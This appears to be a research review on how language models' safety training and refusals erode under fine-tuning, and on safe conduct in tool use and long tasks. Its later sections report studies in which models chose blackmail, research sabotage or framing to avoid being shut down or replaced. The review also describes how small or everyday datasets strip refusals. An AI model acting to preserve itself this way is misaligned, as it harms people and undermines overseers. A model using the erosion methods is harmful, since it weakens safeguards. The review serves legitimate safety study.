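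Maini and colleagues found that the size of an image's subgroup hardly predicted forgetting. This does not refute the theorem, because no subgroup's share fell in their later training data.

### Experiments on resistance

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on data for following instructions, answering truthfully or responding safely. They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data, collected responses from an earlier and a later checkpoint, and trained each checkpoint on the other's responses. If pretrained behavior resists change, training the later checkpoint to respond like the earlier one should be easier than the reverse.

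Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. On the safety data, the 8-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.228 when it went from the last checkpoint back to the first, and 0.271 in the other direction. But six of the nine differences on the safety data were under 3 percent, and the smallest was 0.2320 against 0.2327.

The consistency is notable, but the two directions use different target texts. Even a perfect model has some loss on varied responses, because it cannot predict exactly which one comes next, so the earlier checkpoint's responses may have been more predictable. Also, only the later checkpoint was being trained toward a state it had already been in. Either difference could lower the loss without any pull from the pretraining data.

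### Experiments on rebound

The rebound experiments more closely resemble stripping a model of its safety training. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) first on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A separate model scored the safety of the answers. They did the same with film reviews, training the models to write positive ones and then negative ones.

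The models with more positive or safe training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster when they were trained on a small amount of opposing data, and ended up lower. After the fast initial drop, the decline leveled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to rebound and the leveling off to resistance as the model nears its pretrained behavior.

They found the same pattern when they replaced ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. It also appeared when they reversed the film-review experiment and taught the negative style first.

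Larger models rebounded more strongly. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a faster initial drop followed by a slower decline. A 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded in the film-review task. More pretraining had a similar effect. Ji and colleagues compared checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and the later checkpoints lost their new behavior faster. Earlier checkpoints, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, showed the same trend on film reviews.

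These trends have other possible explanations. A larger model may learn the opposing data faster, just as the larger OLMo model gained more from each exposure to an invented fact. Late checkpoints may also be easier to disturb for reasons unrelated to dataset size, such as the narrower use of internal memory units that Kim and colleagues found in OLMo.

The theorem does not clearly predict the result for pretraining volume either. Going from 2 to 3 trillion tokens raises k by half. Since the change in the alignment fit shrinks roughly as 1/k, that fit should worsen more slowly in absolute terms with more pretraining. Only the ratio of this change to the change in the pretraining fit should grow. The rebound experiments scored the safety and mood of responses and did not measure this ratio.

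### Why more safety data did not protect the model

The faster fall after more safety training is hard to explain by dataset size. A model trained on 10,000 safe examples should have a stiffer alignment spring than one trained on 1,000, so the same opposing data should move it less. Ji and colleagues argue that the model with more training springs back harder because it has moved further from its pretrained behavior. If so, dataset size and distance have opposite effects, and the theorem does not determine which is stronger.

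The larger drop after more safety training needs no special explanation, because it also happens in the two-weight model. There, the fully learned refusal fell further than the half-learned one but still ended higher. The rebound result is puzzling because the curves cross, so more safety training leaves a model less safe after the same opposing data.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports a partial replication that varied the number of safety training steps instead of the number of examples. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Gemma models on safe responses and then on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their baseline regardless of how long the safety training had lasted, and the paper does not report that longer training made them worse.

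Their theory explains rebound without mentioning the size of the pretraining set. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the target text and lowers the probability of everything else, and it lowers most what the model currently favors. In a simplified case, where training on one token affects no other token, the part of each update that comes from the model's own preferences is

rebound = −P(safe) × N(safe) + P(unsafe) × N(unsafe)

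P(safe) is the probability that the model responds safely, and N(safe) measures how narrow its safe responses are. N(safe) is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, so it is 1 if every safe response begins with the same word and 0.1 if the safe responses have ten equally likely first words. Suppose a model responds safely 90 percent of the time and its unsafe responses have ten equally likely first words. The rebound is then −0.89 if all its safe responses begin with the same word, but only −0.08 if they also have ten equally likely first words.

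A second term describes the influence of the new training data, and the sum of the two terms is multiplied by P(safe) × P(unsafe). This product is 0.09 for a model that responds safely 90 percent of the time and about 0.01 for one that does so 99 percent of the time. A model that almost always responds safely should therefore lose that behavior slowly at first, which is consistent with the protective effect of a large margin.

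Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrowness with four safety datasets. The narrowest used a fixed template, the next used several templates, the third was an ordinary dataset, and the most diverse had deliberately varied styles. Models trained on more diverse data were safer to begin with. At equal levels of safety, models trained on narrower data lost it faster, both when trained further on unsafe data and when trained further on a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety.

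These results suggest that the variety of safety examples matters more than their number, at least once a model has learned the behavior. Thousands of extra chat refusals in the same wording would probably add little protection for the assistant that has to refuse at step forty. Neither study varied the setting in which the harmful request appears, so neither tested whether a few examples from long tasks would help. Their results are therefore no reason to leave out examples from a setting that training has barely covered.

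Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as consistent with the theory, not as direct measurements, because they cannot compute the terms of the full equation for a large model. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data and assumes that how examples affect one another stays fairly stable during training.

### Is pretraining the place models return to?

Elasticity also implies that an aligned model should move back toward its pretrained behavior even when the new training data are harmless. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this movement in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, which studies how to adapt a model to one task after another without losing its safety. They proposed that training examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, cause more reversion than others.

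Two aligned models were fine-tuned on three selections of 3,000 examples each from a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. One selection had the largest gradients, one was random, and one had gradients close to the median. The table gives each resulting model's divergence from the pretrained model and from the original aligned model.

| Model | Examples used | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned |
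|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients moved behavior toward the pretrained model and away from the aligned one. This is the best evidence that harmless fine-tuning can cause reversion, and Bach and colleagues propose leaving such examples out to prevent it. The result does not show that the size of the pretraining set causes the reversion. The high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, while the aligned models tended to write long ones, so some of the movement may reflect the loss of a chatty format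 that alignment had taught.

A more direct test gave weaker results. Bach and colleagues compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, using only the thousand weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. In the last layer, high-gradient examples lined up with that direction slightly more than medium-gradient ones. In one part of Qwen's last layer, for example, the cosines were 0.119 and 0.104. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, and the middle layers showed no effect. Bach and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

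The paper also takes the spring formula to mean that pretraining data pull on a model far more strongly than alignment data do. In the analogy, however, the force on the two springs is equal. The larger dataset's fit changes less because its spring is stiffer, not because it pulls harder.

Misaligned behavior is just as easy to reverse. Huang and colleagues trained models on bad responses that made them misbehave broadly, and a few training steps on harmless data removed most of the misbehavior. Elasticity can explain this, since the models were harmless before they were trained on the bad responses. But the result makes it unlikely that safe behavior is especially fragile. Recently trained behavior, whether safe or misaligned, seems easy to undo with opposing data.

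The models also did not fully return to their pretrained state. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety scores had fallen back to about the pretrained level and trained them on safe responses again. Those that had originally received more safety training relearned faster, even though all of them started retraining with similar scores. A pull toward the pretrained state does not explain this difference.

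## Which refusals weaken under ordinary fine-tuning, and what stays inside the model

In most of the rebound experiments, researchers trained models on unsafe answers, which ordinary customers have no reason to do. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that about 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that popular collections of harmless, everyday instructions could also weaken it. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that learning to be helpful might work directly against its tendency to refuse.

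### Which harmless data do the damage

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each version for 200 steps on one of five datasets: two of general instructions and one each of programming instructions, mathematical word problems and medical exam questions. They then sent each version 288 harmful requests. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

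The three instruction datasets accounted for 81 of the 84. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, weakened refusals in all seven main models with every random seed. For example, Llama 3.1 originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca it began a numbered plan, but after training on the mathematics problems it still refused. The mathematics problems weakened refusals in only one model, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Runs with the same model and data differed by up to 26 points depending on the seed.

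The subject of the data seems to matter less than its format. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama 3 on conversations between patients and doctors, and its rate of harmful answers on a standard test rose from 1 to 39 percent. Yet the medical exam questions hardly affected any of the models Cao and colleagues tested. The difference may arise because a doctor's reply to a patient is much more like an assistant's reply to a user than an exam answer is. The model also matters, since the same conversations raised Qwen 2.5's rate only from 9 to 12 percent.

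### Some kinds of request get through more often

Farn and colleagues used a test with 30 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave about four harmful answers in total, all about malware, political campaigning or privacy violations. After fine-tuning on reasoning problems or medical conversations, it gave more harmful answers in every category, with the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Qwen 2.5 also gave many harmful answers about fraud and political campaigning.

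In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern while developing a filter that ranks harmless training examples by how much they are likely to damage safety. They fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 examples that ranked worst. Compliance rose markedly for disinformation, phishing, political campaigning and adult content, but did not change significantly for physical harm or illegal activities. Ordinary data might produce a different pattern, because these examples were unusually damaging. On one test, they raised Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers from 3.5 to 39 percent, while randomly chosen examples raised it to 18.5 percent.

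Rarity could explain these differences if developers trained the models on fewer refusals of disinformation than of violence. Neither study could check this, because companies rarely release their safety training data.

Some refusals may also weaken more because the requests they cover resemble harmless ones. Li and colleagues describe the categories that got worse as requests to generate harmful content. A phishing email looks much like the emails in ordinary instruction data and is harmful mostly because of its purpose. Training on harmless writing tasks would therefore teach the model to comply with requests very similar to those it should refuse, but fewer harmless tasks resemble a request to hurt someone.

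Some refusals may also weaken because the model was already close to answering. In Llama 3, malware and political campaigning were two of the three categories where harmful answers increased most, and both had produced some before fine-tuning. But those were only about four answers, too few to establish a pattern, and harmful answers about fraud increased just as noticeably from none.

### Unequal loss from equal numbers of examples

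Fine-tuning can erode safety training unevenly even when every kind of example was equally common in that training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) taught a Llama 2 model to judge whether statements about 13 demographic groups were toxic, using the same number of examples for each group. They then trained it to answer either science or common-sense questions. With both question sets, its accuracy at judging toxicity fell most for statements about Muslims. In the worst case, accuracy for that group fell 10 points more than the average.

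Every group appeared equally often in the safety training, so exposure there cannot explain this. Pretraining could, since some groups may appear more often or in different contexts in that text, but Ung and colleagues did not measure this. Their task was classification, so the result may not apply to refusals.

They also compared the two orders of training and found that, on average over nine pairs of tasks, the model lost 18 points on a safety task after learning a question-answering task, but only 4 points on a question-answering task after learning a safety task. All the datasets had 2,261 examples, so elasticity does not explain the difference.

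Ung and colleagues suggest that safety tasks leave a model at a sharper minimum, where small changes in the weights raise the loss more. At a minimum, the increase in loss is approximately

increase in loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ ≤ ½ · ρ · |Δ|²

Here Δ is the change in the weights during later training, H describes how the loss curves in each direction, and ρ is the largest curvature in any direction. Two of the three safety tasks had a much larger ρ than the question-answering tasks. The third, a dialogue task, did not, and the model forgot it least. Across the six tasks, ρ explained 85 percent of the variance in average forgetting, although six is a small sample.

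Sharpness does not obviously explain the loss of rare behaviors. In the two-weight model, the curvature of the average loss along each weight equals its input's share of the data, which is 0.99 for the common weight and 0.01 for the rare one. Moving the rare weight far enough to lose the refusal therefore barely changes the average loss. A minimum can look flat without protecting a rare refusal.

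### Fewer safety examples

Because safety data is often secret, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) did their own alignment training in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained a pretrained seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with 1,000, 5,000 or 7,774 safety examples. They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca or on summaries of text-message chats. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

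| Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, chosen at random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000, chosen at random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Models with fewer safety examples ended up less safe, mainly because they started out less safe. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the three rates by 35, 35 and 29 points, and fine-tuning on the chat summaries raised them by 27, 30 and 26. This matches the two-weight model, where the weaker refusal also ended lower because it started lower, but not the rebound experiments, where the curves crossed.

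The losses differ more as a fraction of the safe answers each model gave at the start. Fine-tuning on Alpaca removed a net 44 percent of safe answers from the model with 1,000 safety examples, 37 percent from the model with 5,000 and 30 percent from the model with all of them. Fine-tuning on the chat summaries removed a net 34, 32 and 27 percent, in the same order. This gives modest support to the idea that a refusal is easier to lose when fewer examples back it.

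This is only indirect evidence about rarity, because Hsiung and colleagues reduced the total number of safety examples, not the number for one kind of request. A direct test would train a model on few examples of one kind of refusal and many of another until both were equally reliable, and then compare how much fine-tuning weakened each.

### Similar data, and data that call for a different answer

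Hsiung and colleagues tested whether safety training fades faster when it resembles the data used for later fine-tuning. They used the activations (internal signals) of a chat model without safety training to measure how similar each safety example was to the fine-tuning data. They trained some models on the most similar safety examples and others on the least similar. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the first group gave more unsafe answers than the second in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 10 points.

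Their explanation is that similar examples use the same internal pathways, so later updates change the weights that support refusal. This is interference, as in the two-weight model. But the most similar examples also varied less in how closely they matched the later data, and Huang and colleagues found that narrow safety training wears off faster, so a lack of variety could have contributed. The trend was also uneven, since randomly chosen safety examples did worse than the most similar ones in three of the four comparisons using Alpaca.

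*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how the behavior in the fine-tuning data differs from the model's existing behavior. An aligned model would refuse some harmless requests because they sound harmful. Fine-tuning on examples that comply with such requests moves the model from refusing to complying, just as harmful data would. The researchers found that this change can spread to harmful requests, in three models and on three safety tests. How far the change spreads depends partly on whether the model can fit the new answers by learning a narrow exception.

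This could help explain why mathematics problems do so little damage, since a model would not normally refuse them. It is less clear whether this explains the damage from Alpaca, because most everyday instructions would not prompt a refusal either. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary harmless data did only modest damage.

Having few examples could matter here even if the model refuses reliably at first. If the training data includes few harmful requests from a particular setting, the model may learn to refuse nearly everything from that setting that sounds suspicious. Later training on harmless requests from the same setting would stop the model from refusing them, but could also remove correct refusals.

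### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. They compared aligned models with their pretrained versions on the same harmful answers and found that the predictions differed most at the first few tokens. The chat version of Llama 2 opened 96 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests, but to only 2 percent when the researchers began its reply with an apology and the start of a refusal. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so safety training mostly had to teach it to start one.

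A theoretical explanation comes from Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A token contributes little to the gradient once the model already predicts it with high probability. Suppose the pretrained model gives every later token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its predictions at those positions is then smaller than

C · √(2ε)

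where C limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. With ε at 0.02, the limit is 0.2 · C. Training therefore changes the opening words most and leaves the rest of the refusal nearly as it was. This is an idealized case. In the Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the later tokens had probabilities of roughly one half, at which the limit is too loose to imply anything. The probabilities did rise sharply after the first few tokens, as the theory assumes.

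If all refusals begin with the same words, a change in how replies begin should weaken common and rare refusals alike. This fits the finding that Llama 3 gave more harmful answers in every category. It does not explain why some categories worsened more than others, or why most models kept refusing after training on mathematics problems, whose answers also begin without an apology.

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of an answer most, but they fine-tuned on harmful data. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88 percent.

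### The model still recognizes the harmful request

A model that has stopped refusing might have lost the internal information it used to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which is called erasure. It might also still distinguish them as well as before but answer anyway, which is called suppression.

Cao and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a weighted sum of a model's activations. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. An unchanged probe works only if the fine-tuned model still represents this information in the same way, whereas a newly trained probe could work even if the representation had changed.

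They applied the probes at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply, which is part of the formatting between the user's turn and the model's. They measured how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless requests were, relative to their spread, and divided this by the figure for the original model. A value of 1 means the probe separates the two groups as well as it did before fine-tuning.

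| Where the probe reads | Median if refusal held | Median if refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the reply | 0.87 | 0.38 |

The probes at the end of the request distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. Just before the reply, harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. The shift was larger in models whose refusals had weakened more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between the remaining separation and the rise in compliance. Forgetting, one of the two causes the 2023 study suggested, therefore looks unlikely, at least if it means losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

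Probe scores from the original models were only slightly better than guessing at predicting which refusals would fail after fine-tuning. The probe, applied just before the reply, roughly tracks the original model's inclination to refuse, so its score is a crude measure of a refusal's margin. The results for separating requests that later got through from those the model still refused ranged from 0.45 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Scores taken after fine-tuning did much better, at 0.70 to 0.96. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas likewise found that, within a task, a model's confidence did not predict which answers it would lose. How strongly the new data push on each refusal may matter more than its starting margin.

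Some of the information present before the reply had changed form. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model recovered 67 percent of the original separation there, while the unchanged probe recovered 38 percent. The 33 percent that the new probe did not recover may have been lost.

The near-perfect results at the end of the request depend partly on the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes at that position were less accurate to begin with, but they kept 84 percent of their separation in models with weakened refusals, while probes just before the reply kept 46 percent. A working probe does not show that the model uses the information, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shift before the reply causes the loss of refusal.

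In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) put more weight on internal damage. They identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that govern refusal and tracked them during fine-tuning. As training continued, harmful requests activated these directions less, and the directions themselves moved. The two studies are compatible, because a model can keep recognizing harm while the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal breaks down. Asif and Amiri's evidence of these changes also comes from training on ten harmful examples, which may do more internal damage than harmless data.

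### Outputs change long before internal representations

Cao and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so longer training might still erase what their probes detected. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed models for much longer, using an artificial language whose rules they knew exactly. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. Rules replace it with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and after four levels the sentence has 16 visible tokens. In one version, every symbol had six equally likely replacements. After pretraining a model on this language, they fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of the six.

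The deleted replacements' share of the model's output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. Internally, the model still treated deleted and permitted replacements for the same symbol as equivalent. It could also still interpret a deleted replacement in a text and use it to predict what came next. These abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

The two losses have different causes. The new data consistently favor the permitted replacements, so every update pushes the output the same way, and the total movement grows in proportion to the number of steps. The representations, by contrast, drift because of random differences between training batches. Random movements partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

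steps until the output changes ∝ 1 / η

steps until the representations change ∝ 1 / η²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Tripling it makes the first loss about three times as fast and the second about nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues confirmed both relations with three learning rates. When they also removed the pressure against replacements the model had already suppressed, the representations drifted just as before.

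They found the same two stages in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Its French output broke down before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after that. The model recovered French immediately if French data returned before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less well if the data returned later. In larger programming models, they saw the two stages only in some cases.

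This suggests that refusals may be easy to restore after brief fine-tuning but harder to restore after prolonged fine-tuning. The size of the difference is unknown, because Luo and colleagues did not test refusals, and step counts and learning rates do not carry over directly from a small model to a large one.

### Why the last thing learned is not always the first to go

If models simply lost their latest learning first, the deleted rules at the top of the tree should have disappeared first. Rules at the bottom govern neighboring tokens, and the model learned them early. Rules at the top connect distant parts of a sentence, and it learned them last. Yet during fine-tuning, the model suppressed the bottom rules first and the top rules last. The times fit these relations:

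learning time ∝ 6^(level + 1)

suppression time ∝ 3^(level / 2)

The model took about 216 times as long to learn the top rules as the bottom ones, but only about five times as long to suppress them. The researchers think suppression is faster because fine-tuning can reuse the structure that pretraining built. Their theory justifies the pattern in suppression times only for the lowest level, and they leave open why it also holds at higher levels. The internal representations they tracked, at the three lower levels, began to deteriorate at about the same time, rather than in the order of learning or suppression.

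The bottom rules were also the most common. A sentence uses eight rules at the bottom level and one at the top, and each level has the same number of rules, so each bottom rule appears eight times as often as each top rule. In this experiment, the common rules were both learned and suppressed sooner, probably because a bottom rule has a strong, direct effect on the next token, so the data provide an equally clear signal for learning it and for dropping it.

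The two-weight model behaves the same way if later training reverses the targets of both inputs but keeps their shares at 0.99 and 0.01. The weight for the common refusal, which was fully learned, crosses zero after about 7 steps. The weight for the rare refusal starts at only 0.63 but takes about 490 steps, because the new data rarely include its input.

Hacohen and Tuytelaars found the opposite order in image classifiers, which lost the slowly learned pictures first. Later training left out the old classes entirely, so it didn't contradict any old picture more directly than another, and the classifiers may have lost the pictures with the slimmest margins first. In the artificial language, the later data contradicted the common rules more strongly. Harmless fine-tuning data usually contain no harmful requests, so refusals are more like the old pictures in this respect. But the harmless requests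 may resemble some kinds of harmful request more than others, and refusals of those kinds could fail first, however early or often the model learned them.

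## Safe conduct in settings that training rarely showed: tool use, long tasks and less common languages

Most refusals in these fine-tuning experiments answered short English requests, which safety data usually cover well. But assistants also run programs, work through very long files and talk with people in Swahili or Tajik. A model's safety data may include few or no examples from these settings. With only a few, the model can learn the safe behavior late or weakly. With none, it can only carry over what it learned in other settings, and if that does not produce the safe behavior, later training has no safe behavior to remove.

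### How Anthropic tested three explanations for blackmail

Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail in a scenario where it handled a company's email. It learned that the company was about to shut it down and found evidence of an affair involving the employee in charge of the shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues initially considered three explanations. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such conduct. Bad behavior might have spread from training for other abilities. Or the safety data might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acting as AI characters in such stories often do.

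Two experiments support the third explanation. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not named Claude, though it still misbehaved often under that name. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct partly to a character called Claude. The researchers also trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI behaves well, and then on ordinary chat data. The stories did not target blackmail or similar temptations, yet the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chat data.

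To test the other two explanations, they applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score well, to four versions of a smaller model. Conduct improved even in the version with no special preparation. This is good evidence that the harmlessness training did not reward misconduct. It is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because the run used only environments that target harmlessness and left out the training for other abilities that might have caused the problem.

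The most direct test of the gap started with training environments in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The researchers kept the requests but added descriptions of tools that the model could call, and made the system prompts (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) longer and more varied. The tools were useless for the request, and the model never had to act on its own. Mixing these environments into training made the model's conduct in the test scenarios improve slightly but significantly faster. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment does not show how much the tools contributed.

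All of this evidence concerns how safe behavior is learned rather than how it is lost. Kutasov and colleagues describe the model as reverting to its pretraining, but nothing suggests that Claude 4 ever behaved reliably in these scenarios and then stopped. Its safety data contained almost no tool use, so the safe behavior had probably never extended to these scenarios.

### Why 10,000 demonstrations did so little

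A shortage of examples from the setting does not seem to fully explain the model's misconduct, because adding thousands did not fix it. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The average misconduct rate on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

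The researchers then generated new responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to work within established rules. They removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still declined the unethical option but also discussed its values and obligations. Training on these responses cut the misconduct rate to about 3 percent. The results were similar when the researchers limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

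| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, safe actions with reasoning about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The "difficult advice" in the last row comes from ordinary conversations in which the user faces the dilemma. In one, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to act with less human approval. The assistant calls no tools and has nothing at stake. Still, 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct.

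The advice worked partly because, in the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the advice still differed from the tests, but the misconduct rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added data.

These results make it hard to define a behavior's exposure count. If we count examples in which an agent faces temptation, the advice data contain none and the demonstrations contain 10,000. If we count examples that explain why a good goal does not justify breaking the rules, the advice data contain many and the plain demonstrations few. The second count predicts the results much better. In terms of the two-weight model, explanations seem to overlap with a new setting more than bare demonstrations do.

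Three million tokens probably amount to a few thousand conversations, so this does not mean that a handful of examples is enough. The researchers also worked mostly with mid-sized and small Claude models, and they do not fully understand why their methods work so well.

A model that behaves well in the scenarios it was trained on may still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

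### Documents that explain the examples

A set of demonstrations usually fits several principles, and the model may learn the wrong one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning to influence which principle the model learns. During this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, which describes how it should behave and why.

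They first tested this on a harmless example. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on different documents, then on identical fine-tuning examples of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because the fine-tuning examples were identical, the difference in what the copies learned came from the documents.

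Li and colleagues then tested two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters in scenarios much like Anthropic's, in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The fine-tuning data contained only conversations of one question and one answer. The documents and fine-tuning together reduced misconduct from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen 2.5 and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen 3. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written-out reasoning, reduced it to 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

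The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples the models needed. When the examples had no written-out reasoning, the models reached similar results with about 40 and 60 times fewer of them, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. With the largest sets of examples that included reasoning, Qwen 3 did about as well without the documents. Explanations may therefore mainly speed up learning here, but by then both methods were so close to zero misconduct that the test could no longer distinguish them.

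Explaining rules had some advantage over adding more of them. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer specs of equal length, one that explained each rule and one that split the rules into many detailed ones. Both longer specs reduced misconduct. With the bare rules, Qwen 2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20 percent of cases. Detailed rules cut this to 12 percent, and explanations cut it to 2 percent.

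The agent scenarios were new to these models, but the spec had covered their subject at length, including self-preservation and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a principle in a format that its safety examples never used, but not that it can do so without training on the principle.

It is also unclear how well such effects survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result using other documents, some about misaligned AI and some about aligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI worsened conduct in settings similar to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason at length.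 The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. The two studies used different documents and different later training, and either could explain the disagreement. Similar doubts apply to safety data placed in pretraining.

### The same request, with and without tools

Other researchers have measured how well refusals carry over from chat to tool use, mostly without knowing what the models' safety data contained. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots often carried them out when controlling a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked directly, complied with 12 percent of the requests in chat and 74 percent as a browser agent.

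That comparison changes several things at once, including the system prompt and the form of the reply. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) introduced the changes one at a time in eight open models. They first added a system prompt for agents, then made the relevant tools visible while asking for a reply in words, and finally told the model to call a tool. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each of five models refused.

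| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 100% | 98% | 83% | 79% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference to refusal, but showing it tool descriptions lowered refusal in all eight models. Anthropic had added such descriptions to its safety training. The chat and tool conditions used different methods to judge compliance, which could account for part of the difference in refusal between them.

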